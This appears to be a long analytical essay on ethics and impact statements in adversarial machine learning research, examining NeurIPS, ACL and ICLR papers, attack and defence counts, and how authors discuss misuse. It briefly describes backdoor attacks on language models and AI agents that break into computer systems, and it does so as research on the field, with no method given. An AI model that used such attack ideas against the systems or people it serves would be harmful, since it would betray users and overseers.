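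In their abstract, Albert and colleagues write that most adversarial machine learning researchers at NeurIPS hold both assumptions. Their figures support this for the assumption about robustness. The figures support it for the assumption about attackers and defenders only if the 42 authors who took no position think like the 46 who did, and the study has no evidence on that.

The authors also openly state strong commitments of their own. They want researchers to develop attacks that people can use against harmful AI systems, and they conclude that machine learning is "uniquely compatible with centralized power" and will take effort to resist. They wrote the questions, answered them and settled disagreements without an outside coder. Discussion among four people can correct careless reading, but it is less likely to correct a view that all four share.

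Such a bias would hardly affect simple counts, such as how many statements cite other work (28), but it could affect the code for robustness as a final value, which depends on interpretation. The coders applied this code to statements that present robustness as the goal of the field, and they report that these often call it a prerequisite for using AI in "high risk" or "safety-critical" settings. But someone who writes that self-driving cars need robust vision is treating robustness as a means to road safety, and may strongly oppose a robust watch-list camera. If the coders counted many such statements, the figure of 62 for this code is too high.

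The result would still hold unless the coders had miscoded at least 19 of the 62 statements, almost a third, which would bring the figure below half of the 88. They found only 11 statements that did not treat robustness as a final value. Authors often wrote that the value of robustness depends on where the system is used. One team, for example, noted that no technique for improving robustness works only for applications with a positive impact.

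A missing caveat is weaker evidence about what an author believes. Albert and colleagues partly concede this when they write that most authors do not consider, "or at least do not mention", that robustness can be undesirable. The statements show what researchers thought worth writing in a short compulsory section, and the researchers may have known more than they wrote.

The team also checked all 91 papers for funding sources. Military sources supported 32 of them (35%), other government sources 60 and industry 28, with many papers drawing on more than one. Eight gave no information on funding. These figures show that armed forces were interested in the research, but not whether their money affected what authors wrote, because the published results don't compare the statements of military-funded authors with those of the rest. Albert and colleagues warn against assuming that military money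 leads directly to offensive technology, but they observe that researchers generally failed to discuss how their funding might affect the impact of their work.

### All NeurIPS statements from the same year

Authors in other fields wrote under the same rule in 2020, so their statements help show what was specific to robustness research. Ashurst and colleagues extracted the text of all 1,898 statements. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", while OpenAI's statement for the language model GPT-3 was 4,337 words long.

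The team counted opt-outs by reading every statement of 60 words or fewer, 361 in all, and treated anything longer as a genuine attempt. They found 185 opt-outs, about 10%. This total includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, so a stricter reader would get about 7%. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 24% for optimisation, but 2% for applications and 1% for the social aspects of machine learning.

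By a similar standard, only three of the 91 adversarial papers (3%) opted out, so robustness researchers were more willing than most to write something. They apparently found it easy to say why their work matters, since attacks on AI systems sound dangerous and defences sound useful. But two-thirds of their statements mainly repeated what the paper had already said.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare positive and negative language across the whole conference. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare may mean it as a benefit without using any positive word. They also counted 569 uses of "robust" and "robustness" combined, and 79 of "surveillance". Many uses of "robust" and "robustness" must come from technical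 descriptions, so the gap alone is weak evidence of what authors value.

Nanayakkara and colleagues instead read the statements and coded them by theme. They took the papers in random order and stopped after 300 statements, when new ones were adding few new themes. Robustness or reliability came up in 64 of the 300 (21.3%). Given the sample size, the share for the whole conference is probably between about 17% and 26%. The first author did most of the coding and met periodically with her co-authors to review the themes.

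In these 64 statements, authors presented robustness as a merit of their work, or the lack of it as a limitation. Some connected it to safety in self-driving cars. Others wrote that a system for diagnosing disease should give accurate predictions and report how confident it is. Many described only a technical benefit and didn't say who would gain from it. Some authors also suggested further work on robustness as a remedy, to make AI safer to use.

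Privacy came up in 58 statements, nearly as many as the 64 that mentioned robustness, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found authors on both sides. Some wrote that their method would keep personal data on the user's own device, while others warned that theirs could help to identify people or make surveillance cheaper. For robustness, the team describes no author who worried that a system might become too hard to fool, but they did not count how many of the statements were favourable. Still, they found the same tendency as Albert and colleagues, even though they were not looking for political assumptions about attackers and defenders.

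They also recorded whom authors expected their work to affect. Authors named someone in 193 of the 300 statements (64%), though often only a domain such as healthcare. A robustness researcher can therefore name a beneficiary without asking whether the people a system judges would also benefit.

### Counts since 2020

All three studies describe 2020, when authors had little guidance and few examples, and their habits may have changed since. When NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, Ashurst and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder because authors could discuss harm anywhere in a paper. No one appears to have repeated the count of adversarial papers for a later NeurIPS, so the more recent evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

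Several such counts cover security conferences, but they mostly concern how researchers behave during a project. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) covers 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and finds that papers on human users of security tools generally discuss ethics in detail, sometimes in a dedicated section. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) mentions an earlier count that focused on approval by ethics boards. A board may ask whether participants gave consent, but a researcher who tests a defence on public images has no participants and may never go before one.

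In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 statements of ethical concern from papers in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of language research. The collection can be used to compare researchers' concerns with the public's, but it cannot show how many authors expressed no concerns.

A review of another field suggests that the problem continued after 2020. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) concludes that researchers on AI music write too few ethics statements and often use them without engaging with the ethical implications of their work. It also argues that the NeurIPS checklist teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. Music generation raises different problems from robustness, so this is only indirect evidence.

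### Security research on language models

The closest later count concerns the security of language technology. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed ACL Anthology papers published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 33 dealt with adversarial examples and 33 with backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, makes it misbehave. The other 14 dealt with recovering private text from a model or its internal representations.

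The team left "attack" and "defense" out of their search terms to avoid biasing the sample towards either. They estimate that the sample covers more than 35% of such work at the main ACL venues. They classified each paper as an attack, a defence or both from its title and abstract, because these show how its authors framed it. If a paper had no ethics section, they looked for a discussion in the introduction, conclusion and limitations, then searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic". Even so, they found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers.

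The full annotations published by Lent and colleagues also allow a comparison by year. Authors discussed ethics in none of the six papers from 2019 and 2020, 12 of 19 from 2021, 8 of 17 from 2022, 8 of 18 from 2023 and 11 of 20 from 2024. These small numbers suggest a jump when conferences began to ask for such discussions, but no clear increase afterwards.

Misuse came up in 30 papers (37%), and here it matters what the authors had built:

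| Main contribution | Papers | Discuss ethics | Mention misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 44 | 23 | 19 |
| Defence | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 4 |

All seven defence papers that mention misuse are about backdoors. None of the nine papers on defending against adversarial examples mentions misuse, and only one discusses ethics.

The figure of seven overstates how many teams acknowledged a risk of misuse, because the coders counted any mention of it, even a denial. One of the seven teams wrote that outsiders were unlikely to misuse its defence, and another wrote that misuse was impossible, so at most five of the 30 defence papers raised misuse as a real possibility. Lent and colleagues also found authors who described their defences as free of inherent risk, and one team that presented its defence as morally noble.

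Wenkai Yang and colleagues, who developed RAP, a defence against backdoors, in 2021, disagree most clearly with the idea that publishing a defence carries no risk. They sensibly warned that attackers could study the published defence and learn how to get around it. But their warning concerns outsiders who want to break the system, not operators who might put RAP to a harmful use.

None of the 80 papers discussed dual use, which Lent and colleagues coded separately from misuse. That count depends partly on how they distinguished the two, since they also cite other researchers who define dual use as malicious reuse. Still, if many authors had considered harm from a working system, the coders would probably have found at least one of them.

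None of the papers reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure either. Many authors attacked models they had trained themselves or older public ones such as Google's BERT, for which it is less obvious whom to warn. But authors who tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also did not say whether they had contacted the company, though some may have done so without mentioning it. In a 2024 paper outside the sample, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues said they had told OpenAI about a flaw and waited for a fix before publishing.

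### Authors who build attack tools

Researchers seem to acknowledge danger more often when an outsider could use their product. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers whose authors built AI agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. The current version uses searches from June 2026. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

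In 31 of the 54 papers (57%), the authors recognised what the review calls dual use, mainly the risk that criminals could abuse the agent. Only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricted access to the code or advice to defenders on countering AI attackers specifically. Four (7%) explicitly weighed harms against benefits and explained the decision to go ahead, but 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network.

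The 57% isn't directly comparable with the 23% of defence papers that mention misuse in the count by Lent and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions about different kinds of paper. But it makes sense that the 57% is higher, because criminals are obvious users of a program for breaking into computers, and someone who builds a defence is less likely to think of the customer as a danger.

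Happe and Cito also found that 24 of the 31 papers whose authors recognised the danger reported no concrete countermeasure, so counting statements about harm can reveal little about what authors do to prevent it. If a conference only asks authors to mention possible harm, the share of papers that do so could rise without any of the tools becoming safer.

### The balance between attacks and defences

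Some researchers think the field's main problem is that it produces too few defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. In 15 further surveys for which he could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15.

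The balance varies greatly between conferences:

| Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

These differences affect how far the 2020 statements generalise. NeurIPS is one of the venues where papers on defences outnumber papers on attacks, and people who build defences have a reason to present robustness as good. A similar study of computer vision conferences, where many researchers on self-driving perception publish, might find fewer statements presenting robustness as good and more concern about published attacks.

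Zhang argues that the overall imbalance does not come from a few outliers, since 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences. Its size, however, depends heavily on which surveys he included. One survey, on attacks that treat the model as a black box, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, on certified robustness, meaning mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the output, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys together cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out only the black-box survey lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the certified robustness survey raises it to 1.92.

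Zhang attributes the imbalance mainly to how reviewers judge the two kinds of work. An attacker needs to break only one version of one model to have a result. Someone who proposes a defence has to show that it holds against many attacks, including new ones designed to defeat it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. Companies may also have good defences they never publish, which would make the shortage look worse than it is.

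Zhang considers two objections. One is that researchers must understand the threats before they can build good defences, so a field at this stage should produce more attacks. He accepts this for new areas, but points out that researchers have studied adversarial examples for years and have already sorted the attacks into clear categories. If the imbalance were only a phase, it should have shrunk as the field matured, yet it widened between 2017 and 2022. It seems to narrow after that, but he attributes this to the delay before surveys cite recent papers.

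The other objection is that the field has enough proposed defences and needs help deploying them. Many fail because they are expensive, slow down the system or require new hardware. Zhang largely agrees and extends his proposal to cover engineering, maintenance and more realistic testing. He still wants public research on defences, because other people can't examine or build on work a company keeps private. He leaves open which incentives would work.

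Both objections concern how to make AI systems more secure, not whether every system should be secure. Zhang doesn't discuss that question either, but his classification implies that every system should be. One of his 16 surveys covers techniques that help people avoid face recognition. He counts these techniques as attack research because they evade or defeat the recogniser. By the same logic, a method that lets the recogniser identify those people anyway would count as a defence and qualify for the extra support he recommends.

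## Impact statements read closely: self-driving, assistants and defences

Counting the impact statements that mention surveillance does not distinguish a half-sentence mention from an explanation of who would be watched and why the authors published anyway. That requires reading each statement alongside the rest of the paper, where authors often mention an experiment, a funder or a limitation that bears on the risk.

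### Defences against adversarial attacks

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether image classifiers become harder to fool when they sample a picture roughly as a primate's eye does. One network sampled the centre of its gaze finely and the edges coarsely. Another combined several crops of different sizes around the same point. Under small alterations, the two designs were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network, but neither helped against larger alterations. The first design was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at 62.9% against 61.3%.

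The team's impact statement lists benefits such as self-driving cars that malicious people cannot mislead and greater trust in medical imaging. The harms it lists are lost jobs, surveillance that is "much more difficult to avoid", tighter control by authoritarian regimes, and progress in autonomous weapons. The team also speculates that flaws in realistic models of primate vision could lead to moving patterns that fool people, and so to new kinds of camouflage.

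In this defence paper, the authors recognise that the people a system is used on may be worse off when it becomes harder to fool. They list good and bad outcomes but don't say which they think more likely, or what anyone should do about the bad ones. Just above the impact statement, they acknowledge part-funding from Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, but don't connect it to the autonomous weapons they mention.

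The list also describes robust vision in general rather than the networks this team built, which resist only faint changes to pixel values. A vandal's sticker and a protester's mask are both large changes, so the method does little to bring about cars that can't be fooled or cameras that can't be evaded. It would matter more to people who faintly alter their photographs before posting them, as users of the EqualAIs software do. An impact statement about those people would have been more informative, though less dramatic.

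*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) contains the remark about positive applications that Albert and colleagues picked out in their count. Its defence combines the answers of several small networks. Training generates images that one network misclassifies and teaches the others to classify them correctly, so the networks develop different weaknesses. An attack that fooled one network also fooled another 60% to 70% of the time with one earlier method, compared with 3% to 6% of the time with DVERGE.

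The defence works best against attackers who can't see inside the system and so have to develop an attack on their own model and hope that it carries over. A demonstrator facing a police camera and a vandal facing somebody else's car are both in this position. The authors admit that DVERGE also needs adversarial training to withstand an insider who has copied the networks' parameters.

Their statement contains none of this reasoning about people. They discuss the extra computation at some length, describe higher carbon emissions as a negative impact, and suggest careful tuning and a cost-benefit analysis before anyone adopts the method. They mention military applications only as a place where vulnerabilities need fixing. They conclude that the overall impact is not clear-cut, because no technique for improving robustness can be restricted to "positive-impact applications", however one defines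 "positive".

That is true, and it is a direct rejection of the idea that robustness is good in itself. But it is true of every defence, so the reader learns nothing from it about this one. Yang and colleagues could have been more specific about likely users. DARPA funded the work, and Radiance Technologies, a US defence contractor, employed four of the nine authors. The team offered a remedy for the carbon emissions but none for misuse, and they put their code online without discussing that decision.

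*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) studies when an image classifier can be both accurate and robust, and argues that people will not widely adopt robust models that are less accurate. It says that "the identification of criminal activity" and the steering of self-driving cars both depend on a broader notion of robustness than researchers had studied. The paper does not distinguish between these two uses, although a suspect, unlike a passenger in the car, may have good or bad reasons to want the system to fail. It does raise one concern about the people being identified, which is that overall accuracy can hide poor results for under-represented classes. That concern is about errors, and would disappear if the system identified everybody equally well.

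Recent defence statements tend to be shorter, partly because many are now answers on a form. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) has the shortest. It answers "NA" to the question on broader impacts and explains that there are "no direct impacts from this work". The NeurIPS form defines "NA" as meaning that the work has no societal impact at all, but the explanation rules out only direct impacts. If more training data makes models harder to fool, the finding helps whoever has the most data, which would include large technology companies and some states. The form had room to mention this.

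*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) answers "yes" to the same question, which asks about both positive and negative impacts. The reason given is that the research aimed to identify new factors related to adversarial attacks, so the work "should rather have a positive impact". The answer names no negative impact and no beneficiary. It infers the effect on society from the researchers' purpose and leaves out the purposes other people might have for the work.

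A more technical version of this reasoning appears in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Certified training produces networks whose robustness one can prove. IBP, or interval bound propagation, supplies the proof in steps:

1. The program replaces each pixel value with the range of values that an attacker could give it.
2. It passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a lowest and highest possible score for each class.
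3. It compares the scores. If "stop sign" cannot score below 2.1 and no other class can score above 1.8, no alteration within the bound can change the answer.

The paper gives developers a range of well-performing settings, some favouring accuracy and others robustness. Its authors write that, because certified training is used to obtain "provably safe neural networks", they don't anticipate negative ethical implications. They also sensibly warn that the method may not work as well on other data or against other kinds of attack.

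The word "safe" has two meanings here. The proof shows that an answer is stable, but the ethical conclusion holds only if the answer is harmless. A certified watch-list camera would be provably hard to evade within the bound. If it mistook a passer-by for a wanted man, the proof could also cover that error, and small changes to the image would then not correct it.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) has a better short answer. It offers a statistically rigorous way to assess a system's robustness. "Anytime-valid" means that auditors can check results as they come in and stop whenever they like, and the guarantee still holds. The impact statement names the benefit to practitioners and a harm the method could cause: people might take a weak audit as proof that a system is robust everywhere. This warning is specific and makes clear what auditors should do,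 which is search harder for failures. The people at risk are those who would rely on the system after a lenient audit. As in the 2020 paper on accuracy, however, the harm comes from a system that works worse than its operator believes.

### Perception for cars and drones

The social benefit of research on self-driving perception is usually easy to name. In *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) worked on cars and roadside units that share what they detect, so that a car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. Sharing is difficult because manufacturers use different sensors and networks. In this system, each participant sends a compact map of where things are, and the receiving car translates it into its own internal format. Adding a new kind of participant takes over 81% fewer computing resources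 than with the leading method of adapting one network's output to another.

On the checklist, Zhou and colleagues answered that they had discussed both positive and negative impacts. As evidence, they quoted a line from their conclusion about "enhanced safety in autonomous driving and a reduced risk of accidents". That line mentions no negative impact. On safeguards, they wrote that the paper poses no such risks.

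They do mention a risk under limitations, where they write that manufacturers may be reluctant to cooperate because of commercial competition and possible malicious attacks. A car that accepts messages from strangers could accept a false one, such as a report of an obstacle that is not there. They tested their system with position errors, delays and missing data, all of which can happen by accident, but did not report a test with deliberately false messages. They treated malicious attacks as an obstacle to adoption, although such attacks could injure passengers and other road users.

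The benefit is also less direct than they suggest. Their experiments measured how well the system detects objects. In one simulated test, a detection score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.585 for a single car to 0.618 for four participants. More detections may well prevent accidents, but the number depends on how many of the extra objects the car would otherwise have hit.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that uses a printed pattern to make a car hard to detect for systems that combine images from several cameras into a view from above. When the pattern covered a full-size Audi, four detectors missed the car in 42% to 64% of the cases in which they had detected it in normal paint.

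In their three-sentence impact statement, Lyu and colleagues write that the work is intended to make autonomous driving safer. They acknowledge that malicious users could misuse the attack, but argue that it "primarily serves as a valuable tool" for strengthening driving systems, chiefly through adversarial training, and that it "ultimately contributes" to security by exposing vulnerabilities. Unlike many authors who make this argument, they tested it, by retraining the detectors on 500 simulated examples of the camouflaged car and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars and raises fewer false alarms. The last column gives the share of the loss that retraining recovered.

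| Detector | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| Base, with map segmentation | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| Small, with map segmentation | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |

The authors highlight the base detector, which recovered almost completely, and write that retraining substantially restores performance across all models. This overstates the tiny detector's recovery. The test also used the same camouflage as the retraining, seen from new camera positions. An attacker would design a new pattern against the retrained detector, and the experiment does not show how well the detector would perform against it. The results give some support to the claim that the attack can help defenders, but none to the claim that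 this is its primary use, since nobody measured the other uses.

A fair comparison might have favoured the authors. Each pattern fits the shape of one vehicle, so a different class of vehicle needs a new one. The original took about 20 hours to compute on a single graphics processor. An attacker also has to cover a whole car with the pattern, and anyone inside that car risks being hit. These facts make casual misuse unlikely. The authors include them in the paper but do not use them in the impact statement.

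The team published the code, which makes an attack easier still. One checklist question covers safeguards for the responsible release of high-risk data or models. The team answered "yes" and referred to ways developers could defend their systems, which does not address release. The team attacked research models, so there was no single manufacturer to warn. But the paper opens by naming Tesla among the makers that rely on cameras, and the statement mentions no contact with any of them.

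Ruzicka, Pflugfelder and Cremers (2026) discuss surveillance more openly in *FlyingDrones*. Their dataset contains 9,001 computer-generated frames, most showing small drones in flight, and records the exact movement of every pixel. The typical drone covers 155 of about two million pixels. The dataset fills a gap because no one could label such footage by hand. After the team trained four existing motion-estimation models on 800 pairs of frames, errors on drones fell by 19% to 37% for three of them, and all four became better at locating drones in real footage.

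One paper's impact statement lists airspace safety and collision avoidance that accounts for wildlife as possible benefits. It describes the work as a benchmark, "not a deployable surveillance or tracking system", but notes that such data can still be used for surveillance. It recommends testing for each application, human oversight and clearly documented limits.

The rest of the paper makes that use seem less remote. Aerial surveillance is the first application in the abstract, ahead of airspace monitoring and long-range target tracking, and the discussion includes advice on choosing a model for "practical aerial surveillance". The European Defence Fund paid for the project. The authors therefore describe the same use as a risk in one place and an intended application in another. That isn't improper, since an airport or an army may have good reasons to spot drones. However, the statement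 doesn't identify whom the operator would be watching, even though a smuggler, an enemy soldier and a journalist filming a demonstration can all fly the same drone.

Ruzicka and colleagues released the data and code publicly. They say they added no special safeguards because the images are synthetic, contain no personal information and, in their view, pose no unusual risk for a vision dataset. Most of these authors give no reasons for such a decision. But the reasons here are mainly about privacy in the data, with little about what a better drone tracker would do. Ruzicka and colleagues also recommend human oversight, but anyone who downloads the files is free to ignore that.

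### Assistants that do what users ask

Two papers from 2022 set a standard for discussing misuse of reliable language models. In one of them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the language model GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained it further to produce answers that people ranked highly. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

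The InstructGPT team acknowledged that a model that follows its user's intentions better is also easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation or abuse. They had seen some evidence of this themselves, because InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked to. Such misuse benefits the user but harms other people, who read the misinformation or receive the abuse.

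Ouyang and colleagues also compared ways of releasing such models. Publishing the weights would make harmful uses hard to limit. Keeping the models within a few organisations would exclude almost everyone else. Access through a company's servers would let the company monitor use and cut off abusers, but would reduce transparency and concentrate power in the company. OpenAI chose the last option and earns money from it, so readers may want to treat the comparison with some caution, although it does include the drawbacks of that option.

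Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic were similarly direct in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their method has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of written principles, which greatly reduces the need for people to label harmful text. They wrote that the method, like most ways of controlling AI behaviour, has a dual use. By making it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, it also makes it easier for developers with harmful aims to train "pernicious systems".

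They named a further risk that follows from the method's main advantage. If developers need less human feedback, they may release models that people have hardly tested. But fewer workers would also have to spend their days provoking a model into writing vile things. The authors didn't try to decide which effect matters more. They published the method and its principles but not the trained model, and their discussion of dual use doesn't explain that choice.

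Authors working on reliability have not all followed these examples: Dening and colleagues answered "N/A" for their comparison of survival predictions.

For weaknesses in language models, the question is whether researchers should publish at all. They can argue that determined attackers may find a weakness independently, and that secrecy would leave developers and users unprepared. They can also ask readers to use their test code only for defence. This reasoning compares publication only with silence and leaves out coordinated disclosure, which is fairly simple when one company owns the model. When many companies share the vulnerable design, it would help if researchers stated whom they told, how long they waited, and whether a fix exists.

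### How the wording favours the benefit

Several of these statements include more indirect effects among the benefits than among the harms. Zhou and colleagues credit their paper with fewer accidents, although this would require manufacturers to cooperate, install the system and make cars that react correctly to the extra information. In answering the form's question about risk, they consider only the paper itself. A consistent author would either claim a more accurate detector and no direct harm, or claim safer roads and also take responsibility for discussing forged messages.

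Grammar can also give the benefit more weight than the misuse. Lyu and colleagues put misuse in a subordinate clause, where the attack "could potentially" harm someone, and the benefit in the main clause, where it "serves" and "contributes". Swapping the two halves produces a sentence they would rightly reject for lack of evidence: although the method could potentially strengthen driving systems, it primarily serves to hide cars from them. Their own version also uses the word "primarily", and they have no evidence for it there either.

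Some authors also offer a remedy for the problem that is easiest to fix. Yang and colleagues suggest how to save computation, and Ruzicka and colleagues point out that their images show no real people. Both are good points, but the statements contain no similar suggestion for worries about a hardened military detector or a journalist's drone.

Statements that avoid these habits need not be longer. The two-sentence answer in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a specific mistake that a particular kind of user might make.

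### A one-sided statement rewritten

Suppose a team has developed a defence for software that detects people in video. Certain printed patterns on clothing make such detectors miss the wearer. The new training method lowers the share of wearers whom the detector misses from 58% to 21%. The team tested it on footage from car dashboards and from drones. The paper, the figures and both statements below are invented. The first version is typical of the genre:

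> Adversarial attacks threaten safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving. Our defence makes object detectors more robust and trustworthy. Because the work is purely defensive, we foresee no negative societal impact.

The team could instead write:

> Our training method reduces the share of people a detector misses because of patterned clothing from 58% to 21%. Carmakers could use it to make cars brake for pedestrians in confusing clothes, which carmakers and pedestrians both want. Police forces and border agencies could use it to find people who wear such clothes to avoid being tracked, and those people would lose protection that now works more than half the time. We know of no collision caused by patterned clothing, but people already buy it to avoid cameras. We therefore expect the method to affect people avoiding surveillance more than road users at first, though we have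 no data on deployment. We are releasing the training code and the model trained on dashboard footage so that others can check our results, but withholding the model trained on drone footage. An agency with its own engineers and footage could retrain that model in about two days, so withholding it will mainly delay smaller buyers.

The opening sentence replaces "more robust and trustworthy" with the measured result. "Trustworthy" doesn't specify who should trust the detector, and a demonstrator is unlikely to use the word. Readers can also see from the figures that the defence is incomplete, since the patterns still work about a fifth of the time.

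The next sentences name operators and subjects instead of referring to "safety-critical applications". Carmakers and pedestrians want the same thing on the road, but police and the people they film at a demonstration or a border may not. The team had tested the method on drone footage, so the police example took little speculation. The revised version also describes the loss to subjects in the same units as the gain to operators, which makes the loss harder to dismiss as a vague concern.

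A comparison replaces "purely defensive" because that phrase describes the authors' position in a contest between attackers and defenders, and the reader needs to know who those people are. The comparison rests on two claims that a reviewer could check or dispute: that patterned clothing has caused no known collision, and that people buy it to avoid cameras. A carmaker might reply that the first accident would be reason enough to use the defence. Because the authors admit that they are making a judgement, that reply would improve the discussion rather than expose a false claim.

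The release decision follows from the comparison. Other researchers and carmakers get what they need to check the method and use it on the road, while buyers who want to follow people from the air do not get a finished product. The team acknowledges that this precaution is limited, because a capable agency can use the published code to train its own model. With one more sentence of argument, a stricter author could defend withholding the code as well, and a more permissive one could defend releasing everything because two days is hardly an obstacle.

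The rewritten statement has 165 words, slightly fewer than the average NeurIPS statement in 2020.

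## Surveys, interviews and review records of how authors respond

A team can write frankly about how the police might use its detector and still release exactly what it had planned. Studies therefore have to follow projects over time or ask the people involved to learn whether writing about misuse, or being challenged on it by a reviewer, changes what researchers do. Several groups have done this since 2020, but they studied researchers in AI, language technology or computer security as a whole, and none reports separate results for robustness. Their findings apply to robustness authors only to the extent that those authors behave like other researchers in their fields.

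### What authors changed after an ethics flag

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed ICLR papers that had been flagged for ethics concerns. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged submissions. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

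Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The team looked for later public versions of these in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. Authors often change a paper's title, scope or list of co-authors between conferences, so the team searched for several versions of each title together with surnames and terms from the abstract. They found 6,618 candidates, kept the 601 best matches, read each alongside the original submission and accepted 446 as the same project.

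For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the parts it affected in the two versions. They counted consent, data access, release, oversight and governance as procedures, and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods. If authors had only reworded their claims or their discussion of harms and limitations, the change counted as "mainly rhetorical".

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
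|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors changed methods or procedures in 76 cases, or 17%. Some removed identifying details from their data or restricted access to it. Others added safety evaluations, obtained consent, or got approval from an ethics board. In the other 370 cases, authors did not change the work the reviewer objected to.

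The team also read the complete review histories of 25 cases, chosen for variety, because comparing two versions of a paper can't show why the authors changed something. The research had apparently changed in 11 cases and had not changed in 8. In the other 6, the practice in question already existed before the review. Only four of the 25 cases concerned harmful applications, the category closest to misuse. The rest were about fairness and discrimination (9), responsible research practice (6), and privacy, security and safety (6).

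While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded some of it. After a rejection, the next version often left out those concessions. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and in at least one case that reviewer gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wanted the paper accepted next time therefore had more reason to address the technical complaints than the ethical one.

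The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One mostly added tables and metrics, and thought reviews served mainly to filter papers. Another considered several criticisms fair but cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost untouched, and compared peer review to a coin flip. Three volunteers can't represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the 446 pairs.

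### How much the 17% can tell

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. This blind spot may be large, because they matched no later version to 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Suppose that a tenth of those authors, 141, gave up because of the ethical objection. If they count as having changed course, the share rises from 17% to

(76 + 141) / (446 + 141) = 37%

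The one-tenth figure is hypothetical. Many of the 1,411 may have dropped their papers after bad technical reviews or published a version that the search missed. But the example shows how strongly the result depends on people the study could not observe.

Researchers abandon some work on ethical grounds, sometimes long before review. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas because they found no acceptable way to carry them out. One wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do so ethically on a university network. Most of their examples concerned harm that the experiment itself might cause. Tests on public images don't raise that problem, so this concern probably stops few robustness projects.

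The figure also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most or all of which ICLR presumably accepted. A conference has more power over authors before acceptance than after rejection. NeurIPS used that power in 2021, when it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. But some of the 76 changes might have happened without a flag, since authors also add evaluations and revise their data between conferences when their papers are not flagged. The team did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones.

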